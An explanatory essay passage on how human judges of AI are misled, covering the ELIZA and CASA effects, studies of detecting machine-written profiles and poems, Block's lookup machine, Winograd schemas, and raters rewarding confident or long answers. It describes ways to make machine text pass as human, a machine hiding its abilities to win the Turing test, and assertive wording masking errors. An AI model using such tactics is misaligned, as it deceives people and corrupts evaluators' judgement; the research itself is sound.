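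The experiment can't show how strong the habit is. Garfinkel called it a demonstration and designed it to exaggerate the method he wanted to study. He had no comparison group with a real counsellor, so we don't know whether sensible advice would have satisfied the students more. The students also had good reason to assume the answers meant something, because a university department had told them so. And "yes" and "no" are unusually easy to make sense of because both fit nearly any yes-or-no question. Longer replies leave less room for interpretation, and psychiatrists could see that PARRY's random replies were bizarre. People also interpret replies less generously when their task is to catch a machine. ELIZA did badly in the recent three-party test, although its users in the 1960s had been willing to make sense of very similar replies.

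### Mending a machine's mistakes

In *Artificial Experts*, the sociologist Harry Collins applies a similar idea to machines in general. He argues that nobody can express in symbols everything a community knows, so a machine always lacks some of it. The machine can still take a person's place if the people around it help it or overlook its mistakes. In a passage that the software-testing blog DevelopSense quotes, he compares a computer to a replacement heart, which doesn't do exactly what the original did, so the rest of the body compensates.

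Someone who is 5 feet 9 inches tall can convert their height to centimetres on a pocket calculator by multiplying 69 by 2.54, which gives 175.26. They will write "175" on a form, because they know that nobody measures height to a tenth of a millimetre and that people are slightly taller in the morning. They would probably say that the calculator converted their height. They leave out the rounding, which they did themselves and the calculator had no way to do, because it is such a small and routine step.

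Some repairs are paid work. *Smoothing Out Smart Tech's Rough Edges* (2024) looks at self-service checkouts and content moderation, and argues that human intervention is a permanent part of such systems, not a stopgap until the technology improves. It also argues that this work makes the hype about automation possible, because it goes unnoticed and the systems seem to run by themselves.

Collins's account explains why a machine can seem more capable in a demonstration than it is, but it is an interpretation and doesn't measure how much of a particular machine's apparent ability comes from its users. It also doesn't show that all machines are equally lacking in ability, since some need far more help than others. Collins concluded that people who test software have to judge whether it fits well enough for users to happily "repair" the differences between it and a human, as well as check that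 it runs as designed. A judge of intelligence has to notice those differences rather than repair them, because an interrogator who kindly overlooks a muddled answer gives the program credit for the interrogator's own understanding.

### Are people polite to computers?

People can treat a machine socially while knowing what it is, as Weizenbaum's secretary apparently did when she asked him to leave the room. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford studied this behaviour in the 1990s. According to their theory, Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), people automatically respond to social cues from a computer much as they would to the same cues from a person, without believing that the computer is a person. Nass and Byron Reeves argued that only living creatures behaved socially for nearly all of human history, so the brain had no need to evolve a separate way of reacting to objects that did.

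Some of their findings concern how people judge a machine's quality. According to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on animated online helpers, users preferred computers that flattered them, and liked a computer better for praising another computer than for praising itself. Although a team colour can't make a computer work better, people who shared one with their computer cooperated with it more and thought more highly of it than people whose computer had a different colour. *Talking body*, a study of voices and bodies in artificial agents, cites a similar finding that merely labelling the computer a teammate improved people's opinion of it.

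The experiment that gave the theory its start was about politeness. If a teacher asks students to their face how good the lesson was, they will be kinder than if somebody else asks. Nass and his colleagues wanted to know whether people would spare a computer's feelings in the same way. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure in detail because she repeated it:

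1. A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on the first date. It claimed to choose them to suit the participant, but everyone got the same 20.
2. It set a multiple-choice test of 12 questions and told everybody that they had got the same eight right.
3. It praised its own teaching after marking each answer, so that the polite response would be obvious.
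4. The participant rated the computer on a list of adjectives such as "competent", "helpful" and "friendly", either on that computer or on an identical one in the next room.

The computer never called itself "I" and had no face or voice. In the original study, with ten Stanford undergraduates in each group, it scored 5.6 when students filled in the questionnaire on that same computer and 4.5 when they used another one. Ratings in the first group also varied less, which Nass and his colleagues took as a sign of white lies. The teaching was the same in both groups, so the difference of more than a point came from where people filled in the questionnaire. A maker could exploit this by letting the product collect its own ratings, although the questionnaire's location doesn't change the product's output and so isn't a surface feature.

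Heyselaar ran the experiment with 132 people, most of them students in their early twenties, at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The score was 5.7 in both groups, and the ratings varied about equally. The original difference had been very large, about one and a half standard deviations. Heyselaar's study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference a third as large, so bad luck is unlikely to explain why it found none.

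Heyselaar concludes that the effect was real in 1994 but depends on novelty. Nass's students used computers every day, mostly for email and word processing, but had rarely encountered one that behaved socially. Reeves and Nass had claimed that experience would make no difference, so if she is right, their theory is wrong. Other research she cites fits her explanation. People who chatted for three weeks with a chatbot meant to be a friend found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation, and children's extra learning from a robot tutor disappeared over a similar period.

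There are at least two other explanations. The first study may have been wrong, since groups of ten often produce large differences by chance. Or people may still be polite, but to both computers. Heyselaar points out that participants now tend to assume all computers are connected, so they might have expected the first one to see what they typed on the second. Both of her groups gave about the same score as Nass's polite group, as this explanation predicts, but we would see the same result if they just thought the tutor was fairly good. The novelty explanation also has trouble with a text chatbot from 2003, which people did not treat socially. Heyselaar counts it as no longer new, but few people had much experience of chatbots then.

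The later preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* gives the novelty explanation some support. It reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults do, particularly those between 43 and 51. That is nearly the same generation as the undergraduates in Nass's experiment, who are now in their early fifties. If the original finding had been pure chance, we would have no reason to expect it again among people of about that age.

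These results don't settle how people respond to chatbots, which give far more social cues than an old desktop computer did. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites Heyselaar's result but still predicts that the theory will apply to language models because they are new. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, in which people treat a machine as more than a channel for information only if it gives enough social cues. People who use such machines a lot also gradually learn separate habits for dealing with them. The revision would explain both results, but it makes the theory harder to test, because too few cues or too much experience could explain any failure.

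### When do people see a mind in a thing?

In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo asked why people treat some objects as having minds and not others, and why some people do this more than others. They proposed that it depends partly on what knowledge comes to mind and partly on motives. We know more about being human than about being anything else, so we reason from that knowledge by default, especially when an object looks or acts like a person. People are also more inclined to attribute intentions to something if they badly want to explain or predict it, or if they lack company.

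This theory fits several of the older tricks. ELIZA's replies resembled human talk, so they made users think of what they knew about people. Its users also wanted somebody to talk to, which may have helped. Weizenbaum's five-in-a-row program looked spontaneous because its opponents couldn't predict it. The theory is also consistent with Heyselaar's results with students. People who have grown up with computers know a good deal about how computers behave, so they can reason from that instead of from human nature.

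Reeves and Nass would have objected that this is a different phenomenon. They took anthropomorphism to be a conscious belief that takes effort to keep up, whereas they thought the social responses they studied needed no belief. Asking people whether their computer has intentions may therefore be a poor way to find out whether they are polite to it. The theory of Epley and his colleagues also makes no firm prediction when its factors have opposing effects. An unpredictable chatbot might seem to have a mind, because people want to explain it, or it might seem broken, because its mistakes don't resemble human ones. Somebody designing a trick could use the theory as a list of things to try, but not to predict which will work.

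### What people think machine writing looks like

Experiments on written text can be much more exact, because the researcher knows who wrote each passage and can count which features swayed readers. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, paid 780 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to read five short passages each and say whether a person or a machine wrote them. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes, and the machine was either OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) or GPT-3 (2020). Readers were right 57.9 per cent of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9 per cent with GPT-3, when guessing would give 50. They were no less confident with GPT-3, and about half of their answers were still "definitely".

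The readers' explanations show that they relied on poor clues. They mentioned the form of a text, such as its spelling or tone, nearly twice as often as its content, although GPT-3 already wrote fluent English and was more likely to get its facts wrong. They also disagreed about whether spelling mistakes proved that a human or a machine had written a text. GPT-3 wrote one story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son than at sea. One reader was sure that a machine wouldn't understand such a wish, but GPT-3 didn't have to understand it to write the sentence.

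Clark and colleagues then tried to train another 1,170 readers in a few minutes. Some got written advice, some did three practice rounds with the answers explained, and some practised on pairs of human and machine texts. The three practice rounds worked best, raising accuracy to 55 per cent. Comments about content rose from a quarter of the total to a half, so the readers had learned to look at better evidence, but they found little in it that helped. The improvement was clearest for stories, where people may have started out believing that machines can't be creative, but it wasn't statistically significant for any one kind of text. Other studies have found readers who detect machine text well, but those readers had more preparation.

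### Text chosen to seem human

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, exploited people's beliefs to mislead them. They studied self-presentations, the short descriptions that people write about themselves online. They trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on real ones from Airbnb hosts, OkCupid users and freelancers on the website Guru, then used the models to write new ones. In the three main experiments, 4,000 people judged 7,000 self-presentations, half of them written by machines. Readers typically spent about 14 seconds on each.

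Participants were right between 50 and 52 per cent of the time, and neither technical knowledge nor a university degree helped. In the dating experiment, half of the participants could earn a $3 bonus, more than twice the basic payment, for getting at least nine of twelve right, but they did no better than the rest. In the experiment with freelancers, half of the participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and that made no difference either. Twelve texts may be too few to learn from. People who played a public Turing test many times, with feedback, did seem to improve.

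Yet the participants agreed with one another slightly more often than expected by chance. Their accuracy was too poor for this agreement to come from recognising machine-written text, so they must have shared some mistaken beliefs. To find these beliefs, Jakesch and colleagues measured about 180 features of the texts and had another 1,300 people mark which texts seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then worked out which features were associated with participants judging a text to be machine-written, and which with a machine having actually written it.

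The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the feature made "machine" more likely, and a ratio below 1 means it made "human" more likely.

| Feature of the text | Readers' verdict | Actual author |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare pairs of words | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
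| Contractions such as "I'm" | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | no clear link |
| Family words | 0.91 | no clear link |
| Greater length | 0.90 | no clear link |

Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of a machine, but gave them too little weight. They misread grammar, unusual vocabulary and contractions, taking signs of a human for signs of a machine or vice versa. The signs of a human they trusted most, such as talk of family, use of "I" and length, barely helped them tell the two apart, because the models had learned from real profiles and showed these signs as often as people did.

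The texts did contain usable clues. A simple rule classed a text as machine-written if at least one in three of the people marking it had found it nonsensical or repetitive. This rule was right 58.8 per cent of the time, seven points better than the readers who were trying to identify the author. So people could notice the relevant faults when asked about them, but their other beliefs interfered with their judgement when they were asked who wrote the text.

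Jakesch and colleagues next trained two automatic classifiers to predict whether readers would think a profile was written by a human. The classifiers predicted only about 58 per cent of individual verdicts correctly, but someone who can generate any number of texts doesn't need to predict each reader well. The researchers had the same language models write a large batch of new profiles and used the classifiers to pick the fifth that readers would be most likely to think human. They then showed new participants a random sample of these, mixed with ordinary machine profiles and real ones.

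| Who wrote the profile | Readers who thought it human |
|---|---|
| A person | 51.7% |
| A model, unselected | 51.6% |
| A model, selected to seem human | 65.7% |

The last figure was 71 per cent for freelancers' profiles. If a website contained equal numbers of real and selected profiles, readers who judged this way would be right only 43 per cent of the time (the average of 51.7 and 34.3), which is worse than chance.

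This directly tests hackability. The same model wrote the selected and the unselected profiles, so its ability didn't change, but people's judgements still moved by 14 points in the direction the researchers wanted. As Jakesch and colleagues say, talking about one's family requires no advance in machine intelligence. They suggest treating people's failure to spot such text as a sign of human vulnerability rather than machine ability.

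In one of the selected freelancer profiles, a mother of three and grandmother of two says she lives in beautiful Iowa, loves to make people laugh and is "very well at reading people". The profile is friendly and slightly clumsy, and an employer would learn almost nothing from it about what work she can do. An unselected profile from the same model describes an engineer with thirty years in computing and lists his degrees and the servers he has designed. An employer deciding whom to hire would presumably prefer the engineer, so features that help with one judgement may be useless or harmful for another.

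The experiment doesn't isolate any single feature. The classifiers selected whole texts, so they may have removed some nonsensical profiles along with those that lacked family words. If so, part of the gain came from better writing. The scoring also counted "not sure" as "machine", though Jakesch and colleagues got similar results from the full five-point scale. The profiles were at most 90 words long, and participants couldn't question the writers. An interrogator in a Turing test can ask questions and check the answers for consistency, for example by asking the grandmother from Iowa for her grandchildren's names and asking again later.

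Both models are also obsolete. Repetition and nonsense, the two clues that worked best, were typical faults of that generation, so the percentages don't show how well people would do against a current system. Jakesch and colleagues expected both machine writing and people's beliefs about it to change, but thought it unlikely that the two would match. The more recent conversation tests support this prediction, since judges still treated slang, and sometimes even rudeness, as signs of a human.

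One remedy that Jakesch and colleagues propose is to change how machines write instead of how people judge them. A system could have an "AI accent", a recognisable way of writing that people already associate with machines, and avoid the informal speech that they wrongly take as a sign of a human writer. Readers' intuitions would then be correct, but only if the system's makers cooperated, and a fraudster would have no reason to.

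### Poems by machines

Selection can also mislead readers of poetry, which many people regard as especially human. *Artificial intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, a 2021 paper by Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink, tested whether readers could tell GPT-2's poems from human ones. They couldn't do so reliably when a person had first picked out the best of GPT-2's poems, but they could when the poems were a random sample. The selection helped the poems in roughly the way the classifiers helped the profiles, except that a person made the choices, so GPT-2 got credit for that person's judgement.

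In a 2024 study without an editor, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery used a newer model, ChatGPT 3.5, to write poems in the style of well-known poets. Their 1,634 participants, mostly not experts in poetry, correctly judged whether a person or the machine had written a poem 46.6 per cent of the time, which is slightly but reliably worse than guessing. The five poems that the fewest people thought were human were all by real poets. Porter and Machery argue that the machine's poems were simpler and easier to follow, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real ones for a machine's incoherence. Nonsense had been one of the few reliable clues in the profiles, but it misleads readers who can't tell it from a difficult poem.

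## Is fooling human judges a sound goal for AI research?

In a Turing test, the machine scores a point each time a judge mistakes it for a human, much as a reader might mistake a ChatGPT poem for a poet's. People have used the test as a definition of intelligence, as evidence of it and as a target for research. It fails as a definition, but it can provide some evidence if the judges ask demanding questions. It makes a poor target because a developer can often raise the score more by studying the judges than by improving the machine.

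Similarly, a high thermometer reading is good evidence of fever, but nobody would define fever that way, and a nurse whose only aim was a lower reading could dip the thermometer in cold water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also separates the question of whether the test is a suitable goal for AI from the question of what passing it would prove.

### Block's stored conversations

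The philosopher Keith Gunderson criticized the test in 1964 by describing a similar game. An interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall, somebody on the other side steps on it, and the interrogator must say whether a man or a woman did so. A box that drops rocks on the foot might mislead the interrogator as often as a person would, but in a completely different way, and it could do nothing else. The analogy is weak in one respect, because dropping rocks is a single skill. An interrogator in an open conversation can raise any subject, so a machine must be able to do a great deal to keep up.

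Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that copes with every subject and still isn't intelligent. Ned Block, also a philosopher, first pointed out that human judges can go wrong in two ways. They may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a mindless one because they are gullible. He thought it silly to make the nature of intelligence depend on either failing. So he supposed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could say exactly what counts as a sensible reply, and defined intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. His machine meets this improved definition:

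1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because people can type only so many words in that time.
2. They keep the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would.
3. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line.
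4. After each new remark, it searches for conversations that match everything said so far.

The list would be enormous. If the interrogator could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the machine would need to cover 10⁶⁰ different conversations. But it would only be looking up its replies, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block answers the objection that programmers are responsible for everything any computer does by contrasting his machine with one that people had equipped with general methods of learning and solving problems. If his machine makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of that exact pun for that exact conversation, whereas the second machine would deserve the credit for its own replies. He compares his machine to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's games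 are brilliant, but we stop admiring him when we learn how he does it.

Block's argument refutes the definition, because it describes a machine that would pass every test of a given length without being intelligent. It doesn't show that language models lack intelligence, since they compose replies that nobody wrote in advance. To decide whether they are intelligent, we would need to know something about how they compose those replies.

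Diane Proudfoot, the philosopher who wrote *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, defends a different kind of definition. She thinks Turing treated intelligence rather like a colour. A tomato is red if it looks red to normal people in ordinary light, and a machine is intelligent if it seems so to an average interrogator in the imitation game. According to a blog's notes on her *Rethinking Turing's Test* (2013), she answers Block by adding the word "actually", so that the definition covers only what happens in the real world. Nobody can build Block's machine, so it is no longer a counterexample.

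This reply deals with Block's machine but not with gullible judges, since a simple program that fooled average interrogators would count as intelligent under this definition. The comparison with colour is also flawed, because people often stop calling a program intelligent once they learn how it works, while a tomato still looks red to someone who has studied optics.

### How much can a judge prove by asking questions?

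Stuart Shieber, the referee who had criticised the Loebner Prize, defended the full Turing test as evidence of intelligence. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he concedes that Block is right in principle, but argues that passing a well-run test could be as good as proof in practice.

An interactive proof, an idea from computer science, lets somebody check a claim by asking unpredictable questions. Suppose a man claims that two huge networks of points and lines have different structures, and a woman can't check this herself. She secretly picks one network, shuffles its points and asks him which network the result came from. If the networks differ and he can compare them, he will always know. If they have the same structure, he can only guess, and his chance of being right is one half in a single round but only about one in a thousand for all ten of ten rounds.

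Shieber applies this reasoning to conversation. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to at most half of all possible lines of questioning, and a judge tries k of them at random. The chance that the machine will handle more than three-quarters of those k is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and 1 in 10²⁷ for k = 1,000.

To rule out Block's machine, which has memorised its replies, Shieber estimates that the universe could hold 10¹⁸⁴ bits of information, which he generously rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so it soon exceeds any such limit. At roughly five bits of information per English word, a conversation of about 140 words, less than a minute of speech, has more possible versions than the universe could store. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, about 800 words would be enough to exceed that limit.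 The machine therefore couldn't hold even a short conversation with somebody free to ask anything.

But the calculation rules out only luck and memorised replies, not a shallow method that fits on an ordinary computer, and Shieber says that some argument other than Block's might still defeat the test. It also holds only if the judge can recognise a sensible reply. If judges take evasion for wit, asking 1,000 questions instead of 100 will only repeat the mistake, and adding judges won't help if they all share the same bias. The questions must also range widely, but interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games seldom tested knowledge or reasoning.

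An interactive proof also convinces only the person who asks the questions. Anyone can produce an impressive transcript by asking only questions that the machine handles well, which Shieber calls a "cooked demo". Readers of the transcript can't tell whether the questions were unpredictable. Weizenbaum's published ELIZA conversation therefore couldn't show readers how the program would have answered their own questions.

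The philosopher James Moor, whose work Shieber discusses, had made a more modest claim in 1976, that passing the test would be good evidence of thinking, though new evidence could later overturn that conclusion. Douglas Stalker replied that a pass was better explained by the machine following a program. But a machine could follow a program and also think, so this explanation barely competes with Moor's. The tricks that earlier chatbots used are much better rival explanations. If a list of insults is enough to explain an argument with MGonz, the argument is weak evidence that MGonz can think. A judge can strengthen the evidence by asking questions that a machine relying on such tricks would probably get wrong.

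In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) thought that suitable questions could expose any computer that hadn't experienced the world as people do. His "subcognitive" questions probe associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing. In an earlier paper, for example, he proposed asking how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. Language models have since picked up many human associations from text alone, so such questions may be less decisive than he expected. If he was right, though, an intelligent machine with a different body or history would fail too. Failing the Turing test is therefore weak evidence that a machine lacks intelligence.

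Some evidence suggests that imitation games can track ability when the judges are not people. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models imitate one another. In each game, a copy of the imitated model judged whether it was talking to another copy or to an impostor. The scores separated strong models from weak ones much as standard benchmarks do. The judges asked more science and logic questions than human interrogators usually do, though they also used style. When the researchers told them to ignore style and ask substantive questions, the models' relative performance stayed fairly stable. Nine models are a small sample, and imitating another model isn't the same as imitating a person, but the results support Shieber's view that much depends on the questioning.

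### Would better judges help?

Proudfoot argues that Turing's design already protects against the ELIZA effect, because the interrogator has to compare the machine with a human. In a two-party test, an interrogator who sees a mind in everything would call every machine human. In a three-party test, the same interrogator would see two minds, have to guess which is the human, and be wrong about half the time. Being too ready to see minds no longer favours the machine over the human, and interrogators have a reason to resist it because it can make them lose the game.

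Comparison with a human gives only incomplete protection, however. Researchers usually treat a win rate of about 50 per cent as a pass, and a panel of completely credulous judges would produce the same rate. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, saw this as a basic flaw in the design, because an experiment that looks for no difference can't show whether there was none or the judges didn't look hard enough. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA. The comparison also doesn't correct for a bias that favours one witness, such as the belief that slang is a sign of a human.

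Choosing different judges can make the problem worse. Gonçalves points out that ordinary people are prone to the ELIZA effect and experts to the AI effect. AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford describe how the standard for intelligence changes. Pascal's mechanical calculator astonished European scholars because arithmetic was then a rare intellectual talent, but people familiar with calculators are not impressed. ELIZA seemed quite human when it was new, but by the 1990s contest judges dismissed programs at the first hint that they resembled it. The same machine could therefore fail a test that it would have passed ten years earlier.

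An expert who looked inside Block's machine would be right to stop calling it intelligent, because people had thought of every reply for it. But understanding how a machine works doesn't show that it isn't intelligent. If expert judges dismiss every machine because they understand how it works, no developer can meet their standard. With lay judges, a developer may succeed by adding typos to the machine's replies.

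### Levesque's questions with definite answers

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, thought the problem was open conversation itself, because a machine that has to pass for a person needs a false identity and can dodge any question that might expose it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who also wanted a better test, gives an example in Scientific American from a conversation with the program Eugene Goostman. Asked how many legs a camel has, it answered "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It said a millipede has two legs, then repeated its camel answer for an ant. It followed each answer with a joke or a change of subject.

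Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, asks what we learn when a program imitates intelligent behaviour well by using superficial tricks. For example, people can work out whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase by thinking about its short legs and the height of the jumps. A program could instead search for any mention of crocodiles in steeplechases, find none and answer "no". It would be right, but the same trick would give the wrong answer for a gazelle. Levesque concludes that AI researchers should study what intelligent behaviour depends on rather than settle for a convincing appearance of it.

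With Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, he proposed a test made up of Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Language Hat's *A Better Turing Test* quotes the best-known one: "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big." What was too big? If we replace "big" with "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

In a good schema, a small change to the wording changes the correct answer, and knowing which words tend to occur together shouldn't help. A sentence saying that a racing car overtook a school bus because it was going so fast would make a poor schema, since a program could link "fast" with "racing car" without understanding overtaking. The program has to choose one of two answers, so it can't joke or change the subject, and nobody's impression of it affects the score.

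Commonsense Reasoning, the organisation that promoted the Winograd Schema Challenge, thought the Turing test mainly measured people's ability to judge deception. At first the schemas looked much harder to cheat than the Turing test. According to Language Hat, even the best programs in an early contest did no better than guessing. Scientific American (2017) described the schemas as useful for distinguishing comprehension "from mere simulations of it".

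By 2019, however, language models that developers had trained further on similar problems were getting more than 90 per cent of the Winograd schemas right, as Davis, Morgenstern and others acknowledged in their 2023 paper *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. These scores didn't settle whether the models understood the sentences, because the vast amounts of text they had learned from may have given them statistical clues that the designers hadn't noticed. Other researchers wrote a much larger set of schemas, called WinoGrande, and filtered out many that could be solved by word association. The best model at the time scored 79 per cent on it, compared with 94 per cent for people. Later models scored higher, but that didn't settle whether they understood the sentences either.

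The schemas kept judges from being charmed or distracted, but developers could still exploit regularities in the test. A fixed set of questions may even make that easier, because a model can learn from published examples. Jones and Bergen think the Turing test has an advantage here, because an interrogator can invent questions and pursue a weakness. Goostman, for example, gave absurd answers to a few questions about legs. Levesque's objection is therefore stronger against undemanding conversation than against conversation in general.

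### What happens when passing becomes the aim?

Some researchers did make passing the Turing test their goal. Hayes and Ford, who thought this goal was harming the field, quote a 1993 textbook that defined AI as the attempt to build a system that could reliably pass the test. To win, a machine would have to monitor the impression it was making, hide any inhuman talents and persuade the judge that its human opponent was the machine. Hayes and Ford call such a machine "an artificial con artist". They mention a Loebner winner that sometimes mistyped a word, then corrected it at human speed. A machine that can do sums instantly would have to hide this, so the goal gives developers a reason to conceal useful abilities or leave them out.

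They also complain that an imitation game recognises only complete success and can't measure progress. This is too strong, because researchers can compare win rates, but a higher win rate need not mean a more capable machine. A persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so a team trying to raise its score would have learned to work on the persona. They argue, too, that half of humanity would fail, since the judge must call one of the players a machine. That would be roughly true of a single round against a perfect imitator, but the same person might win the next round.

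Hayes and Ford's best-known argument compares AI with flight. Early inventors copied birds, which made sense when nobody knew how birds flew. Progress came when the Wright brothers and others tackled separate problems, such as lift and control, with whatever methods worked. No aircraft can land on a branch or pass for a bird, but nobody regards that as a failure of aeronautics. Hayes and Ford thought AI researchers should likewise build machines that extend human abilities, since there was "no shortage of humans". French (2012) also argues in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* that computers should interact with people instead of imitating them.

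The history of language models supports only part of this argument. They became fluent by learning to predict the next word in human-written text. This is a form of imitation, and it turned out to be much more productive than the comparison with birds suggests. But the training didn't involve a judge whom the model could fool with charm, because developers could check each prediction against the word that actually came next.

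Passing the Turing test also becomes weaker evidence of intelligence once developers aim for it. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a school inspector who is impressed by pupils who can discuss the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart, until it emerges that the school expected those questions and taught nothing else for three years.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of intelligence when developers build systems to pass it. As an invented example, suppose that one system in ten is intelligent and that none were built to pass the test. If 60 per cent of the intelligent systems and 1 per cent of the others pass, a system that passes has an 87 per cent chance of being intelligent. Now suppose that developers work on passing, and that 80 per cent of the intelligent systems and 40 per cent of the others succeed. The chance that a system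 that passes is intelligent falls to 18 per cent.

Gonçalves argues that Turing anticipated this problem and that blaming him for it is unfair. Turing wanted a machine that learned, and expected it to pick up human fallibility without special coaching. In a 1951 lecture he warned that a teacher could arrange a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form chosen beforehand. He regarded this as cheating, "almost on a par with having a man inside the machine". Gonçalves concludes that a machine built specifically to pass the test doesn't qualify, which would exclude ELIZA and most of the contest winners.

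Gonçalves reads Turing's game as a thought experiment about what digital computers could do. Turing was content to use chess as a test of machine intelligence until critics such as the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson insisted that language was the real challenge, so he based the game on language. Gonçalves says that Weizenbaum recast the game as a question about how easily machines mislead people, and that the Loebner contests then made it seem that the whole idea was to run practical tests. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, never thought of holding such a test.

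This defence convincingly answers the charge that Turing wanted superficial chatbots, but it goes too far in keeping trickery out of his game. In the 1950 paper, Turing wrote that a machine "programmed for playing the game" would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic to confuse the interrogator. He also spoke of waiting until the end of the century and then "doing the experiment". In a 1952 radio discussion that Shieber quotes, he proposed sensible arrangements for a test that somebody might actually run, in which a jury would judge several times and sometimes meet a real man, so that it couldn't just say "machine" every time.

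The recent passes would also be doubtful under Gonçalves's condition. Language models do learn, but Jones and Bergen chose GPT-4.5's persona because it had worked best in earlier trials, which looks much like special coaching. Gonçalves nevertheless thinks that passing the test has taught us something about language. It has shown, for example, that a machine can master a language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. This discovery is important, but researchers made it by building language models and could have made it without testing whether judges mistook the models for people.

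Anyone who wants to prevent fraud has a reason to measure how well a machine can fool people. Jones and Bergen point out that the Turing test directly measures whether a model can make people believe it is human, an ability that somebody could use to spread misinformation or manipulate people into giving things away. Testers who want to measure this risk should include personas, slang and any other trick that works, because a fraudster would use them too. A high score would then be a warning that the model could be used to deceive people.

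## Do raters reward style over correctness?

Most people who rate chatbots today know that they are dealing with machines, and their task is to say which of two answers is better or how likely an answer is to be right. Companies use these judgements to rank models and to train new ones. In experiments that vary style and accuracy separately, untrained raters give some weight to accuracy, but they miss many errors and rate longer or more confident answers higher even when the content is no more reliable.

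### Longer explanations and confident wording

The simplest way to isolate style is to keep an answer the same and change the explanation that comes with it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with exam and trivia questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They took answers from three language models, including GPT-3.5, and had the models write nine versions of each. Each version had one of three levels of confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Then 179 people on Prolific each read answers to 40 questions, one version per question, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

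People trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, participants were more confident in the right one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The difference between 54 and 57 could be due to chance. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time.

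A developer could exploit this judgement by lengthening the explanations, which would make every answer seem more reliable. But Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that the models often got wrong, and their participants knew little about the exam subjects. When participants chose their own answers with GPT-3.5's help, they were right 51 per cent of the time, about as often as GPT-3.5 alone. People who know a subject can also use their own knowledge to judge an answer.

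Participants also had more confidence in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am not sure". The researchers had chosen the wording regardless of how likely the model was to be right, so it was not a sensible basis for confidence. In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

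Confident wording can also hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told five language models to sound either assertive and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers marked which answers contained factual errors, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked about 300 of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

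| Style of answer | Crowd found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If the researchers' figures are right, the crowd ranked the three styles by accuracy in exactly the wrong order. The crowd judged cautious answers the least accurate, but the researchers found the fewest errors in them, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers checked only about 50 or 60 answers in each style, so their own ranking could be due to chance, and they knew what they were testing. A more solid result is that the crowd's error count was 22 points below the researchers' for assertive answers but only 5 points below for cautious ones.

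Hosking and colleagues also asked other workers to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. One reason may be that raters form a general impression first. When the researchers paired an answer with the wrong question, workers rightly called it irrelevant but were also more likely to call it factually wrong, even though its facts had not changed.

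### Wrong answers in good English

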